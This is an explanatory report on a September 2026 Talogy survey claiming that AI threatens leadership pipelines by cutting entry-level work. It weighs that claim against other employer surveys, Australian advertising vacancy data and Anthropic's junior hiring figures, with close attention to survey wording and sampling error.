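# AI, entry-level jobs and the supply of future leaders: the September 2026 Talogy report and the evidence around it

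## The September 2026 report and the survey behind it

On 17 September 2026 Talogy, a company that sells employee assessments and leadership training, announced that 78% of the human resources (HR) and talent leaders it had surveyed saw artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to the supply of future leaders. The concern is based on the familiar path to management, in which new recruits start with routine work, learn the business by doing it, and move up. AI systems now do a good deal of that work, so a company that relies on them may have few people ready to lead some years later. Economists, consultancies and employers disagree about whether companies are hiring fewer young people, whether AI is the reason, whether the juniors who remain still learn what they need, and whether any of this will lead to a shortage of leaders.

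Talogy's announcement, *78% of HR and talent leaders warn AI poses a threat* (2026), accompanied a new guide for employers on what the company calls "intentional development". The phrase means, roughly, that employers should plan how junior staff acquire judgement instead of assuming that daily work will teach it. A day later, Wilson (2026) covered the findings for the trade magazine *Human Resources Director* in *AI is squeezing entry-level jobs, and future leaders with them*. Wilson described the 78% more precisely as respondents concerned that organisations would lose critical leadership skills over the long term, because AI is taking over tasks on which junior staff once trained. The article also cited figures from the consulting firm PwC on junior job advertisements that ask for senior skills, and quoted Ali Shalfrooshan, Talogy's director of science strategy, who argued that leadership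 development has to begin "at the early career stage".

### The company and its products

Talogy sells products that address the problem it describes, including leadership programmes for everyone from first-time managers to top executives. On its sales page, it tells employers to treat the strength of their leadership pipeline as a top priority. In May 2026 Talogy (2026) launched a product for identifying and developing "high potential" employees. To support the launch, it reported from its own research that 91% of HR staff and 88% of leaders still used subjective performance ratings. In July Talogy (2026) introduced a Human-AI Collaboration Model, which describes the judgement, curiosity and connection with other people that an employee brings to work with AI, and built it into Caliper, its main personality test. In an August release, Talogy reported that employers struggle to assess AI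 skills, and Dawn Curless, its vice-president for global marketing, offered the company's assessments as the remedy. The September release, with its guide, followed four weeks later.

Talogy's commercial interest does not make the survey figures false. The firm has spent decades testing employees for large organisations, so it has good access to HR leaders and some idea of what to ask them. But that interest may have influenced which questions it asked and which answers it put in a headline. A finding that HR leaders were not worried about their future managers would have been of little use in marketing and would probably have gone unnoticed.

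Talogy was more cautious in an earlier blog post, *How AI is taking over jobs*, than in its September headline. In the post, the company accepts that hiring of graduates and other early-career staff is down, but names the weakening world economy as the key reason and AI as one factor among many. It calls reports that AI is replacing all entry-level roles largely overstated. One of its examples is the e-commerce company Shopify, whose chief executive makes teams prove that AI cannot do a job before they may ask for new staff. Talogy writes that entry-level hiring was still rising even there. The blog post and the September warning can both be right, since a company may keep hiring juniors while the work it gives them changes.

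### Why junior jobs have doubled as training

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating entry-level jobs and entry-level work as the same thing. An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no work experience in the field. Researchers identify these jobs by the worker's age, the job title or the years of experience an advertisement asks for, which is partly why their results differ. Entry-level work is the set of tasks employers usually give people in those jobs, such as drafting routine documents, checking records or assembling the figures for a monthly report. An employer can hand half of these tasks to an AI system and still keep every junior by giving them other tasks, or stop hiring juniors after a year of poor sales even though the tasks haven't changed.

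A leadership pipeline is the succession of people who move from junior through middle to senior posts, and from whom an employer chooses its leaders. A company that hires no graduates this year saves their salaries immediately, but notices the shortage of managers only years later, when those graduates would have been ready for promotion.

Junior jobs help produce future leaders because of what people learn in them. *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, attributes the judgement of great managers to years of repetition, supervised practice and error correction, with increasing exposure to exceptions and ambiguous cases. ("Agentic" organisations let AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks of several steps, do part of the work.) For example, a junior analyst who compiles a monthly sales report mostly copies figures in the first months,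 and learns along the way which of them are reliable. A supervisor catches mistakes before they do any harm. Later the analyst notices that one region's numbers look wrong, finds out why and explains it to a manager. After some years the analyst decides what the company should do about that region. If an AI system compiles the report from the start, the company still has its report, but the analyst has lost an easy first exercise. Whether something else can replace that exercise may well depend on the trade.

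The arrangement suited employers because juniors served what Talogy calls a "dual purpose". They performed basic tasks, and some of them grew into people who made strategic decisions and managed others. The basic tasks needed doing anyway, so the training was more or less free. Once software does those tasks more cheaply, the employer has to justify a junior's salary mainly by what the junior will be worth later, perhaps to a different employer. The World Economic Forum (2026) makes a similar point in a June article, and predicts that organisations that do not treat the matter as a design flaw will hit "a leadership wall" within five years. That is much sooner than one would expect if the shortage were to begin with people who are only now failing to get their first jobs, since few of them would have held leadership roles by 2031.

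Talogy's survey is an employer survey, a poll of managers or HR staff about what their organisation does, expects or fears. Its evidence is what 207 people reported. It does not use AI exposure, the score economists usually start with when they study whether AI is behind a change in hiring. AI exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up, so occupations that are mainly physical score low. It does not measure jobs lost, because high exposure may mean that an employer needs fewer people, or that each person gets more done and the employer takes on more business.

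### What the 207 respondents reported

The fullest set of results is in Talogy's *The AI assessment gap*, a short summary for prospective customers. The respondents were senior leaders in HR, recruitment and staff training. According to Talogy's August release, *The AI capability gap* (2026), they worked in the United States and the United Kingdom in seven sectors, though the release lists only six: manufacturing, retail and commerce, financial services, healthcare, technology, and the public sector.

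According to Talogy, 93% of organisations reported that AI is moderately or significantly reducing entry-level work. This figure concerns the work given to junior staff, not the number of junior jobs. A company that had closed its graduate scheme could truthfully have given this answer, but so could one that had hired more graduates than ever and given them an AI tool to write their first drafts. The summary contains no figures for how many juniors these organisations hired, this year or in earlier years, so evidence of a fall in hiring has to come from elsewhere.

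The size of the reduction respondents had in mind is also unclear, because Talogy reports "moderately" and "significantly" only as a combined share. The milder answer may have been common, since 99% had seen AI change how their organisation designs roles but only about a third called the change "major". Respondents named analytics and reporting (69%) and administrative and operational work (53%) as the functions most affected, and juniors have often started in both.

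Only 46% of the organisations had fully deployed AI for producing content. Talogy says this is often because employees start using tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot before HR or the leadership formally introduces them. In such cases, HR leaders are reporting on a change that began without them. They may know that people use the tools but have a much vaguer idea of which tasks the tools have replaced, and for whom.

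On the leadership pipeline, 83% were concerned that AI-driven changes to roles will or might create gaps. Talogy does split this figure, with 43% choosing "will" and 40% choosing "might". Somebody who puts the chance of a gap at one in ten can honestly choose "might", and so can somebody who thinks a gap is more likely than not. Only the 43%, about 89 people, forecast a gap. That is still a lot of senior HR people expecting trouble in an area they know well, but it is a weaker headline figure than 83% or 78%.

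Although leaders were concerned, only 38% felt "very prepared" to adapt job descriptions and career paths for AI, and 63% described their own AI training for staff as "somewhat effective" rather than "very effective". The other 62% were not necessarily unprepared, since many may have chosen an answer such as "somewhat prepared". But most did not claim to be very prepared to redesign career paths, which employers would need to do if junior tasks no longer led to more senior roles.

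### Three different figures of 78%

The figure 78% is attached to three different claims in accounts of the survey. In the September coverage, it is the share of respondents who fear a long-term loss of leadership skills. In the August release and the summary, it is the share who have difficulty assessing AI-related skills, which is also what HR Dive, a trade news site, reported. The August release also uses 78% for the share who wanted future assessments of AI fluency to go beyond skill with the tools and cover critical judgement and data literacy (the ability to make sense of data).

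In a sample of 207, each 78% figure represents 161 or 162 people, but not necessarily the same people. Two groups of that size must share at least 56% of the sample and could overlap completely; only the individual answers would show how much they do. A reader who sees "78%", "207 leaders" and "Talogy" in two articles a month apart may mistake the second for confirmation of the first. Difficulty assessing whether an employee uses AI well is a current measurement problem, with no direct bearing on whether the company will have enough managers in ten years.

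In the September headline, 78% warn of a threat to "leadership pipelines", but in Wilson's account the 78% refers to leadership skills. The survey's result on pipelines was the 83%, of whom nearly half said only "might". Skills and pipelines are related, but an organisation could have plenty of candidates for promotion who lack judgement, or a few excellent ones and nobody to follow them.

The September figure very probably comes from the same questionnaire as the August results. Both are based on 207 respondents, described as HR leaders, recruitment managers and learning specialists, and two separate surveys would be unlikely to have identical totals. This is still an inference, because the leadership-skills result appears in neither the August release nor the summary. Neither those two documents nor Wilson gives the wording of the questions, when people answered them or how Talogy found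 its respondents.

The missing wording matters because it could have affected the answers. If the question ran roughly as Wilson reports the finding, it assumed that AI is taking over the tasks that once trained juniors and asked whether the respondent was concerned about the result. A person who doubted the premise would have had no good way to say so. It also takes little to count as "concerned". Most people responsible for staff development will admit to some concern about losing leadership skills, from almost any cause, and Talogy offers no comparison with other causes such as retirements or tight training budgets.

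### RISE and the research on 6,000 people

Alongside the survey result Talogy presented a scheme of the skills that it thinks organisations need to protect. It goes by the name RISE, after four headings:

- responsiveness, or openness to adapting
- insight, the ability to think critically
- sustainability, by which Talogy means staying resilient through change (the word has nothing to do with the environment here)
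- effectiveness, turning ideas into results by working with others.

According to Wilson, Talogy draws here on research with more than 6,000 employees, managers and talent professionals around the world. This is a different group from the 207, so its size does not support the 78%. Wilson does not say whether the 6,000 filled in a questionnaire, took a test or rated their colleagues, and without knowing that we can learn little from the size of the group. To show that the four skills make leaders, a researcher would have to measure them in people early in their careers and find out years later who led well. Showing that AI threatens those skills would require comparing juniors who did the routine work themselves with juniors who had AI do it. A survey of what people consider important would not establish either claim, even if it were very large.

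The headings are hard to object to, but they are also very general. Insight and effectiveness resemble the judgement and connection in Talogy's July model, and an employer could have wanted all four qualities in a manager at any time in the last fifty years. The survey respondents had somewhat different priorities. When Talogy asked for the leading capabilities in a workplace with AI, they most often chose proficiency with AI tools (48%), followed by data literacy (43%), adaptability (42%), problem solving (40%) and, last of the five published, judgement and critical thinking (36%). Talogy sums up the list as "largely transferable, softer skills", although the top two are technical. Junior work is supposed to build judgement, and its loss is the main concern of the September release, so it is odd that only just over a third of these leaders chose it. They may have been thinking of what a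 company needs now rather than what its managers will need later.

### Sampling error, and what it leaves out

Suppose that Talogy had drawn its 207 respondents at random from all the senior HR, recruitment and learning leaders in the two countries. The result would still differ a little from the true share among all such leaders, by the luck of the draw. Statisticians usually express this as a 95% margin of error: if one drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would come out within that distance of the truth. For a share p in a sample of n people the margin is approximately

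1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.78 and n = 207, the square root is about 0.029, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. The 78% would then be compatible with a true share between about 72% and 84%. The same calculation for the other main results gives the following.

| Answer | Share | People (approx.) | Margin, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moderately or significantly reducing entry-level work | 93% | 193 | ±3.5 points |
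| Role changes will or might leave gaps in the pipeline | 83% | 172 | ±5.1 points |
| Concerned about long-term loss of leadership skills | 78% | 161 | ±5.6 points |
| Role changes will leave gaps in the pipeline | 43% | 89 | ±6.7 points |
| Very prepared to adapt job descriptions and career paths | 38% | 79 | ±6.6 points |

On this assumption, the sample is large enough to support the broad conclusions. A clear majority is concerned, and probably only a minority say outright that gaps will appear, since even the top of the range for that group is just under 50%. The sample is too small for much finer detail. If respondents were split equally between the two countries, a 78% result for either one would have a margin of error of about 8 points. With about 30 people in each of seven sectors, the margin would be around 15 points, so the survey could hardly support a claim that, for example,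 people who work in banks are more worried than people who work in hospitals.

All of this assumes a random sample, and nothing published in August suggests that Talogy had one. It may have used a commercial survey panel, its own customers or a mailing list, and each would bring in different sorts of respondents. People who worry about AI and talent are presumably more willing than others to answer a survey about them. If worried leaders were twice as likely to take part as unworried ones, a true share of 64% would appear in the results as 78%. That error of 14 points is well over twice the margin in the table, and recruiting 20,000 respondents in the same way would not reduce it.

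Talogy often writes "93% of organizations", but the respondents were individuals, so unless each came from a different employer, the percentages describe people rather than organisations. They also count a company with 200 employees the same as one with 200,000. Even if exactly 93% of organisations had reported less entry-level work, readers could not calculate from that figure what proportion of all entry-level work had disappeared or how many young people were affected.

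### Asking employers and counting hires

Some weaknesses of the Talogy survey are common to employer surveys of any size. The answers are opinions from people with a stake in the subject. A head of learning and development who reports that the company risks losing its leadership skills is also making a case for their own budget. Opinions about causes are even less reliable. An HR director knows that the company hired fewer graduates than last year, but even economists with millions of payroll records find it difficult to determine whether AI, interest rates or earlier over-hiring explains the drop. News coverage may also have influenced the director's view. And a single survey has no baseline. HR leaders may well have been anxious about the next generation of managers before ChatGPT, and without earlier answers to the same question it is impossible to say how much of the 78% is new.

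Hiring records avoid most of these problems, but they don't show how the work itself has changed. A payroll file can show that a company employed a junior analyst on a similar salary in 2022 and 2026, but not that the second one no longer compiles the monthly report. If AI is taking work out of junior jobs without changing the number of jobs, the people who assign the work will notice before statisticians do, so it makes sense to ask them. Employers' expectations also matter because they influence decisions. A company that believes its supply of future leaders is at risk may protect its graduate scheme, while one that believes AI will soon do managers' work too may not.

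The most useful questions for that purpose are specific ones about things the respondent has seen, such as which tasks juniors did two years ago and no longer do, who checks their work now, and how many the company hired each year. HR departments keep at least the hiring numbers on file. The closest result Talogy published in August is the 93% who reported less entry-level work, without a list of the tasks or a count of the juniors.

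## Employers who say AI is cutting junior jobs and fear a shortage of leaders

Talogy's respondents described a loss of entry-level work. Other HR leaders and executives say that employers are also cutting entry-level jobs, and that a shortage of managers will follow. Rola Helou, who heads the national body Chartered Professionals in Human Resources Canada, warned in August 2026 that employers who cut off their supply of future managers now will be "in a crisis in a few years". Her reasoning, in Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026), is that new managers learn from the people they will replace, so a company without juniors has nobody to take over.

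According to Statistics Canada figures cited in the same article, vacancies for people with less than three years' experience fell between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while those for people with more than five years' experience rose. An ordinary slump would probably have reduced both, so Canadian employers seem to have shifted towards experienced people. The reason isn't clear from the figures. Helou suspects that screening software is partly responsible. If an advertisement specifies three to five years' experience, an automatic filter may reject every recent graduate before a person reads the application. In that case, AI would be keeping juniors out by filtering their applications rather than by doing their work.

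Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, argued more broadly that a firm that hires nobody at the bottom must find its senior people somewhere else. "Organisations are pyramids," he said at an event of the law firm Mallesons, also in August, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is quietly killing the job that made you a leader* (2026). Walsh also worried that a lawyer who never drafted contracts as a junior may not notice which clauses an AI system has got wrong, which could leave the firm with no one able to supervise the software. Cilla Robinson, a partner at Mallesons, said senior lawyers are anxious that juniors are already "outsourcing their brain" to legal AI tools.

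In October Anna Crow, head of people and culture at the accounting network Plus More Group, said in Human Resources Director's *AI adoption challenges HR leaders to rebuild the entry-level pipeline* (2026) that juniors now need good judgement much earlier. Crow added that "the runway for junior team members to learn this is much shorter". Sam Kidd, chief executive of the legal software company LawVu, doubted that young lawyers learned much from gathering documents. Kidd thought they learned by overhearing how senior colleagues structured deals, and worried that AI had arrived when many juniors no longer sat near those colleagues.

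### What employers have already done

The research and consulting firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 110 heads of HR in the last quarter of 2025, and 22% reported that at least one business leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI automation. Gartner's question is one of the better ones on this subject because it concerns something that has already happened, which a head of HR is well placed to know about.

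The 22% comes to about 24 people. "At least one business leader" could be the head of a single department in a company that recruits graduates everywhere else, so the result does not show how many jobs have gone. The other 78%, a figure unrelated to any of Talogy's, reported no such leader. With a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be nearly 8 percentage points. The answers were already more than six months old when Gartner released the result in July 2026, a long time in this field, so the share may well have risen since.

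Kaelyn Lowmaster, a director analyst at Gartner, warned that companies cutting their early-career pipelines altogether "risk creating significant workforce challenges down the road". Gartner's explanation is partly that a company that trains no one must recruit experienced people from outside, often at a premium. This claim is easier to believe than a leadership crisis, and more modest, since a company can survive paying too much for its managers.

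The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which runs the GMAT entrance exam for business schools, got a higher figure. One-third of the more than 600 recruiters in its worldwide survey said they were replacing entry-level jobs with AI, as did 40% of those in technology. *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) reported the results in *Fortune* in June. More than half of the respondents recruit for Fortune 100 or Fortune 500 companies, so very large employers weigh heavily in the results. These percentages don't measure how many jobs each employer replaced, which could be ten junior posts or an entire graduate intake.

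GMAC's Sabrina White gave a milder interpretation of the survey than the article's headline. She said that employers are automating routine tasks in coding, data processing and customer service while still investing in people who can apply judgement. GMAC estimates that the median starting salary for holders of a bachelor's degree fell from $75,000 to $72,000, while the figure for experienced people hired from industry fell from $110,000 to $107,500. If companies were all competing for experienced staff to replace their juniors, salaries for experienced hires would probably have risen, though these estimates cover only one year.

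### Plans for the next two years

Employers' plans are more drastic than their reported actions, though the figures need careful reading. The consulting firm Korn Ferry surveyed more than 1,670 talent leaders worldwide for an October 2025 report. CIO Dive reports that more than four in ten companies planned to have AI take over some roles, and gives figures of 58% for operations and back-office roles and 37% for entry-level roles.

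The 37% figure for entry-level roles and the 58% figure for back-office roles are almost certainly shares of the companies that planned to replace any roles. Only about four in ten companies had such plans, so the 58% cannot refer to all companies. On that basis, about one company in six planned to replace entry-level roles (37% of 40-odd per cent).

Korn Ferry argued that cutting entry-level hires could save money in 2026 and 2027 but lead to a leadership crisis later. Jeanne MacDonald, who runs its recruitment outsourcing business, urged employers to weigh innovation against "developing the next generation of leaders". Only 11% of the talent leaders thought their executives were well prepared to lead through the transition to AI. If that judgement is right, executives who cut junior roles may not have thought much about where their successors will come from.

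Business Chief's article *Oliver Wyman* reports that 43% of CEOs in the consultancy's 2026 survey planned to reduce junior roles over the next one to two years, up from 17% a year earlier. The article calls this a doubling, but 43% is about two and a half times 17%. Another 17% were shifting their hiring towards juniors, and about 30% towards mid-level staff, up from 10%. John Romeo, Oliver Wyman's chief executive, said that CEOs now look to mid-level and senior employees to drive productivity.

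This is probably the strongest survey evidence for alarm, because these respondents can carry out their plans. CEOs with the longest planning horizons were the most likely to plan headcount cuts, which Oliver Wyman took as a sign that they expect permanently leaner companies. Yet 67% were still planning or piloting their use of AI, and more than half said it was too early to judge whether AI was delivering the promised productivity. Many of the planned cuts therefore depend on gains the CEOs have not yet seen. Helen Leis, who leads the firm's work on leadership, said companies will want mid-level people to manage AI agents, but first "they need to learn the company and the job".

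A survey by D2L, a company that sells learning software, got nearly the opposite answer. Of the more than 500 US HR leaders surveyed, 64% expected their entry-level hiring to increase over the next 24 months and only 12% expected it to decrease. D2L's results page, *The AI Displacement Theory*, still warns of a "missing rung" on the career ladder. It also reports that 30% of leaders were moving toward hiring fewer juniors and having experienced employees use AI to do the juniors' tasks.

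The 30% and the 12% are hard to reconcile. Perhaps some leaders expect juniors to be a smaller proportion of a growing intake, or understood the two questions differently. The HR leaders' answers contrast even more sharply with those of Oliver Wyman's CEOs. HR leaders may know more about next year's recruitment, but CEOs set its budget. HR leaders also tend to like graduate schemes, which they run. A survey in two years comparing both groups' forecasts with actual hiring would be more informative than another round of forecasts.

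### Percentages of a small group

D2L also reported that 58% of HR leaders who expected to hire fewer juniors because of AI foresaw a shortage of qualified senior leaders within five years. The figure appears to support Talogy's result, but it may describe a small group. In a survey of 500 people, the 12% who expected any decrease in junior hiring would number 60, and the 56% of those who gave AI as a main reason would number about 34. If these are the people D2L means, 58% of them is about 20, or 4% of everyone surveyed.

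D2L may instead have counted the 30% who were shifting their strategy, in which case the 58% would represent about 87 people, or 17% of the sample. Either way, a claim that "58% of HR leaders expect a leadership shortage" would be badly wrong. We also can't assume that everyone else expected no shortage, because D2L published no answer from them. Across the whole sample, 77% were confident in their current ability to develop future strategic leaders. D2L considers this confidence misplaced, since 74% had no active programme to replace what juniors used to learn on the job. It may be right, but a reader who has seen only Talogy's 78% would not expect HR leaders in another survey to be so confident.

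Avature, which sells recruitment software, surveyed more than 180 HR and recruitment professionals, most of them at organisations with over 30,000 employees. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Most concerned employers fear AI will gut entry-level jobs* reports that 76% of respondents who were concerned about AI's influence on early-career positions believed it would significantly reduce entry-level hiring. The figure covers only those concerned respondents, so it does not show that three-quarters of employers expect AI to gut entry-level jobs. If half the respondents were concerned, the 76% would be 38% of the sample. It is also not very surprising that people who worry about early-career jobs expect fewer of them.

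In a less prominent but more useful result from Avature, 30% of respondents chose a smaller future leadership pipeline as the hidden cost of hiring fewer entry-level employees, 15% chose the loss of knowledge that colleagues pass on to each other, and 11% chose the expense of relying on experienced hires. The 30% is far below the shares Talogy got by asking about concern. When people have to choose between worries, fewer pick any one of them. Asked whether AI would change the total number of jobs at their company in the next 12 months, 19% expected a decrease, 16% an increase and 35% no noticeable effect.

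Surveys by companies with other products to sell have produced more optimistic results. International Workplace Group, which provides flexible office space, reported that 82% of senior leaders believe AI is speeding the rise of younger leaders, and that 92% would appoint somebody from Generation Z to a senior post. Executives can say this in a survey without having to act on it, but the result does show how easily a company can get large majorities for either the optimistic or the pessimistic view, depending on what it asks.

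### The "career diamond"

In August 2026, Seramount, a firm that advises HR departments, said in *Shrinking Entry-Level Roles Put Leadership Pipeline at Risk* (2026) that AI is turning the traditional company from a pyramid into a diamond. The pyramid has many juniors, fewer people in the middle and a handful of executives, while the diamond has a wide middle and few people at either end. Joe Infantino, the firm's senior director of research, warned that companies that fail to adjust "will struggle to cultivate competent leaders". In an earlier D2L survey that used the same image, 48% of all respondents expected a diamond if current trends continued.

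The longer paper, Seramount's *From Career Pyramid to Diamond* (2026), explains how the diamond is supposed to form. Unskilled generalists lose their jobs first, because companies automate or outsource their routine work. Technical specialists are next, as AI tools match the narrow expertise that once got them hired and senior employees use AI to do technical tasks themselves. With fewer entry-level openings, applicants overwhelm HR, and hiring managers look for people who already have the skills. The company then fills more of its senior roles from outside. Employees get development later and less evenly, and some become managers with less preparation than their predecessors had.

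A company with a diamond-shaped workforce, with few junior staff and many in the middle, canneasily fill its mid-level jobs from within because it has too few juniors to promote. It relies on other companies to keep training people, so the structure is reasonable for one company but would work poorly if the entire industry adopted it.

Seramount's researchers reviewed the existing literature and interviewed HR chiefs and other executives. Those methods are a good way to work out how companies might become diamonds, but they cannot show how many have. Many of the paper's statistics describe problems that have little to do with AI. Only 20% of HR professionals had confidence in their supply of future leaders in 2024, and 60% of first-time managers receive no leadership training. Those problems arose in companies built as pyramids. Seramount argues that employers therefore have no slack left,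 but its evidence fits at least as well with the view that the pyramid was never as good at making managers as people now remember.

A company could have plenty of middle managers and still lack candidates for top jobs if those managers are going back to operational work. BoldHR, an Australian workplace research firm, classed 47% of middle managers as "order-takers" in a 2026 study with 1,627 respondents, and found no increase since 2024 in the proportion it placed at its highest level. BoldHR's founder, Rebecca Houghton, said managers under pressure to be productive are returning to operational work.

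### Vacancies in Australian digital advertising

The trade body IAB Australia has surveyed digital advertising employers in Australia about their vacancies every year since 2021. Its May 2026 survey covered 54 companies that own media or sell advertising technology. Entry-level roles had fallen to 1% of vacancies, while 49% of open roles required more than six years' experience, according to IAB Australia's release (Einsteinz, *Australian digital advertising talent pipeline under pressure*).

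The 1% is entry-level jobs' share of vacancies, as Mediaweek's *Entry-level jobs near extinction in digital advertising* (2026) correctly reported. AdNews' *Recruiters warn of pipeline collapse as adland culls juniors* (2026) wrongly gave it as their share of the workforce. That is implausible, since 7.5% of people in the industry are under 25, according to IAB Australia's own data. The difference matters because a company can employ many juniors and have no junior vacancies in the month of the count.

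Only 40% of the companies, about 22, had an open role of any kind, and the industry's vacancy rate was 2.4%, the lowest on record. If that rate is a share of all positions, multiplying it by the entry-level share gives a rough idea of how many openings a beginner could have applied for. The earlier figures come from Mediaweek's *New IAB report reveals digital advertising industry job vacancy rates have dropped* (2023).

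| Survey | Vacancy rate | Entry-level share of vacancies | Entry-level vacancies per 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 11.8% | 27% | about 32 |
| July 2023 | 4.5% | 14% | about 6 |
| May 2026 | 2.4% | 1% | about 0.2 |

About four-fifths of the fall in openings had happened by July 2023. ChatGPT was then eight months old, and few companies can have reorganised their junior jobs around it so quickly. The end of the post-pandemic hiring boom is a likelier explanation for that part. But AI could have contributed a good deal to the later fall, from 6 openings to almost none.

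The trend was also uneven. Buaya (2024), in *Increase in "juniorisation" of digital advertising and ad tech industry workforce*, reported that over three-quarters of openings that year were for people with one to five years' experience. Most of these jobs were not for complete beginners, but IAB Australia's review described a shift towards juniors only two years before it warned of their disappearance. With so few vacancies, a handful of employers can change the percentages considerably.

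According to PPC Land's account of the review, Australian digital advertising had a record first quarter in 2026, with revenue up 15.3% on a year earlier. Poor sales therefore do not explain the recent decline. Companies were earning more without recruiting beginners. This could be because AI was doing the beginners' work or because the work had moved abroad, and 25% of the companies said they had increased offshoring.

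Recruiters who spoke to AdNews in June feared for the industry's future. Justin Randles of Mercury Talent compared the industry to airlines after the pandemic, which could not get back the baggage handlers and flight attendants they had laid off. He said that people of 26 or 27 with three or four years' experience increasingly hold jobs that graduates could have got five years ago. Marie Galinsky of Tribe Talent blamed AI in part, but also said that smaller teams with heavier workloads have less time to train anyone. Jimmy Sutton-Hill of Aquent Australia pointed to the large number of experienced candidates on the market. If one of them will accept a similar salary, an employer sees little reason to take a risk on a beginner. This explanation does not depend on AI, and it suggests that some junior hiring would return if experienced people became scarce.

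Pauly Grant, chief talent officer for the Asia-Pacific region at the advertising group Publicis, disagreed. Grant told McCleery (2026), in *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring*, that Publicis had tripled its hiring of coordinators, a common first job in the trade, over the previous year. Grant did not give the number hired, which could be small even after tripling. Grant's claim and the 1% figure can both be true, because Publicis runs advertising agencies and IAB Australia surveyed media owners and advertising technology companies. Beginners may have a better chance at agencies than at the companies that sell them advertising space.

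Other agency executives accepted the warning but said that junior jobs would survive in a different form. Luke Povee, general manager of the agency Yango, said that if the industry drastically reduces its intake, "we eventually run out of experienced people to promote". Sally Lawrence of the agency Enigma expected a gap in capability within five to ten years if investment in beginners stopped. Jonette Brooking of Bonfire asked whether agencies would reinvest the time AI saves in people or keep the money as profit.

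### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reported in October that junior positions had become a smaller share of its technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). According to figures from the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and since early 2025 from 21% to 14% of all staff in technical departments.

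Both figures are shares, and Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, with the number of technical hires still rising. Because 9 is a third of 27, Anthropic would have hired as many juniors as before if its technical hiring had also tripled, and fewer if it had grown by less. The number of juniors on the staff almost certainly rose. If 61% of a 1,000-person company is technical and 21% of those staff are junior, it has 128 junior technical staff. If it grows to 3,000 people, with 56% technical and 14% of those junior, it has 235. These are Anthropic's percentages, and although the periods they cover do not match exactly, they are hard to reconcile with a company getting rid of its juniors.

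Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* coverage, says that "entry-level technical hires dropped from nearly 30% to 9%" but doesn't explain what the percentages are shares of. A hurried reader could think that Anthropic had cut its junior hiring by two-thirds.

The evidence that AI influenced hiring is better for Anthropic than in most of the surveys, because the company asked the managers who do the hiring. In April 2026 around a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers reported hiring less because of AI. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark explained why the company prefers experienced people. Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work. He said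 "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", so the company looks for people who already have good intuition. Clark expects other industries to follow.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that Claude can do the work of employees, and researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In July 2026, however, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who co-wrote the October report, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). His argument is compatible with the October report's findings, since a company can change whom it hires long before the national unemployment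 rate moves.

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. That seems plausible for the use of AI agents, because the company has reorganised its work around them earlier than most. Anthropic is a less reliable guide to the supply of leaders, because it can attract experienced engineers whom other companies trained, and most employers would struggle to do the same.

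## The view that junior jobs are changing, not disappearing

Anthropic probably employs more junior engineers than it did a year ago, although they are a smaller share of its technical staff. Optimists about entry-level jobs expect something similar in the wider economy. They think AI takes over the routine part of junior work and employers ask more of beginners, but the jobs survive and may even multiply. PwC has the most data supporting this view, several employer surveys also support it, and companies including IBM say they are acting on it.

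### How cheaper work could create jobs

Suppose that an accounting firm needs ten hours of staff time to prepare a small company's accounts, and AI reduces this to five. With the same clients, the firm needs half as many hours. But if it also halves its price, companies that used to do their own accounts may become clients. Economists describe how strongly sales respond to price with a number called the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. If staff time is the firm's only cost, the price falls in step with that cost and the elasticity ε stays constant, then the total hours of work are proportional to

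h^(1 − ε),

where h is the number of hours per set of accounts. With an elasticity of 1.5, halving h raises total hours by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, total hours fall by about 29%, because too few new clients come forward.

Even if total hours rise, the firm could give the extra work to experienced accountants who check the software's output. Juniors benefit only if they can do some of it. Optimists think they can, because a junior with AI can start on harder tasks. If software compiles the monthly sales report, a new analyst can spend the first weeks investigating one region's odd figures, a task that used to come later. Juniors also cost less than experienced staff, so they become better value if AI narrows the gap in output. Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, said that with the right tools school graduates can "punch above their weight", according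 to Fore (2026), in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*.

In *Entry-Level Hiring and AI* (2026), a webinar held by the US education non-profit Strada, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller suggested pairing a 30-year veteran who knows the business with a second-year employee who has a computer science degree and knows the AI tools. This is a good reason to hire some juniors now, but it may be temporary, since veterans can learn the tools, which are getting easier to use.

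PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses the history of the spreadsheet to explain its theory. Spreadsheets took over many of the harder parts of bookkeeping in the 1980s, and the number of US bookkeepers and accounting clerks began to decline slowly. Financial analysts used the same software to do analyses that had been impractical by hand, and their numbers rose steeply. The example could also support a pessimistic view, because somebody hoping to start as a bookkeeper in 1995 would have found fewer openings, and the new analyst jobs may have gone to people with different qualifications.

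### PwC's billion job advertisements

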